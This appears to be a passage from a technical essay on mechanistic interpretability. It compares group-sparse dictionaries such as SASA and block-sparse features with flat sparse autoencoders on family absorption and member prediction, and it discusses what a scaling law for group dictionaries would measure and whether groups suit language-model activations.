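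The unit of evaluation raises the same problem. The robot study measures how well a single feature predicts variables such as gripper position, and how much removing a single feature shifts the arm's predicted movement. Groups did better on both measures, but a group gives a probe three numbers where a latent gives it one, and removing a group takes out three directions. Dalili and Mahdavi handle this better in their test of member prediction by comparing one group of six with up to six latents.

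A third option is to match reconstruction quality and let the number of active coordinates differ. Their results for 12,288-column dictionaries allow this comparison. In the table below, the first four dictionaries have similar next-token scores, and so do the last four.

| Dictionary | Active coordinates | Next-token score | Family absorption | Member prediction, 6 coordinates | Member prediction, 24 coordinates |
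|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA, 20 groups | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| TopK | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| BatchTopK | 30 | 98.8% | 37.3% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| SASA, 40 groups | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 99.3% | 48.1% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2% | 45.9% | 59.9% | 76.9% |

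SASA needs about four times as many active coordinates to reach the same score, though fewer active units. Its advantage in family absorption mostly disappears. At the lower score, it is level with the Matryoshka SAE, whose result varies by 13 points between seeds. At the higher score, it leads TopK by 7 points, which is less than either method's standard deviation.

SASA's member-prediction results depend much less on what the comparison holds fixed than its absorption results do. SASA leads by a wide margin at the lower score, and clearly at the higher score when the classifier may use 24 coordinates. The member-prediction results are the strongest evidence in these experiments that groups keep the members of a concept family together.

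### What a scaling law for groups would measure

A scaling law predicts how a dictionary's error falls as its size and training data grow. The simplest form for a group dictionary trained to convergence would be

$$L(G) = L_\infty + A\,G^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that remains however many groups there are. All three constants may depend on the group dimension $b$ and the number of active groups $k$. The most useful thing to learn is whether $\alpha$ is smaller for groups than for single directions. If it is, flat SAEs gain more from each increase in width, and an advantage seen in small group dictionaries need not survive in large ones. The shrinking advantage that Fel and colleagues found on DINOv3 points that way, but they varied the width only eightfold.

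The published figures don't determine the exponent. With 120 active coordinates, doubling SASA's columns from 12,288 to 24,576 raised its next-token score from 98.5% to 98.7%, so the shortfall fell from 1.5 to 1.3 points. Because the scores are rounded, this drop is consistent with any exponent from about 0.10 to 0.31, even if $L_\infty$ is zero and only the width changed. At 16 million columns, the predicted shortfall would be about 0.7 points with the smaller exponent and 0.2 with the larger. The flat SAEs in the same comparison already have shortfalls of 0.3 to 0.4 points with 24,576 columns.

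Wider dictionaries also need more training data. In the DINOv3 sweep, every dictionary made three passes over its data on the same schedule, so at fixed $k$ the average group in a dictionary of 32,768 groups was active an eighth as often as in a dictionary of 4,096. If the widest dictionaries needed longer training, the sweep underestimates the benefit of width. A proper study would train each size until its error levels off and record how many tokens that takes, as Gao and colleagues did for flat SAEs.

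It would also have to compare dictionaries at equal compute. With encoding compute fixed, doubling $b$ halves either the number of groups or the number of tokens. A researcher could vary $b$ at a fixed amount of compute and find the best result for each value. If the best $b$ stayed above 1 as compute grew, that would be good evidence that groups are worth using at scale.

Besides reconstruction, the study should track at each dictionary size how many groups die, how many groups represent a known feature such as the months, and how well subspaces match between seeds. These measurements would show whether a wider dictionary finds new features or splits old ones.

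### Whether groups suit language

Fel and colleagues, who developed BSFs, suspect that applying group sparsity directly to video or to language, where flat SAEs are largest, would mismatch the structure of the activations, much as a flat SAE mismatches a sum of manifolds. They expect hierarchical, temporal or overlapping structure to require other kinds of units. One reason for concern is that their derivation assumes each group switches on independently of the others, but in text a topic persists over many tokens, and a token about dogs is also about animals.

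Measurements on GPT-2 suggest that language models have some of the low-dimensional structure that groups need, but that it spans more dimensions than groups of six assume. Explaining 90% of the variance takes 14 dimensions for prompts about time and 33 for prompts about geography, far fewer than the model's 768 but more than the six in each SASA group.

Dalili and Mahdavi also divided raw activations into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each. Combining up to 16 of these subspaces explained 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for the best single subspace of 256 dimensions. Both methods can use 256 dimensions for an activation, but the first chooses them from 4,096 directions. A flat dictionary that could also choose up to 256 of 4,096 directions might do as well or better, so the test is evidence for sparse selection in general rather than for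 groups in particular.

Published flat SAEs give a rough estimate of how much groups could shrink a dictionary. The same researchers clustered similar decoder directions and counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many directions as dimensions on GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many on Mistral-7B. If these clusters are split features, groups could represent them with about half the columns. This reduction is worthwhile but much smaller than the exponential one that the covering theorem allows when only one latent can be active.

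The robot models combine language with vision, and groups have captured structure that spans both. One group in π0.5 is active on images of containers and on the words for them, and different words occupy different regions of its three-dimensional code. The online BSF for Qwen3-8B already applies groups to a language model, and Goodfire says it is building architectures for discovering manifolds.
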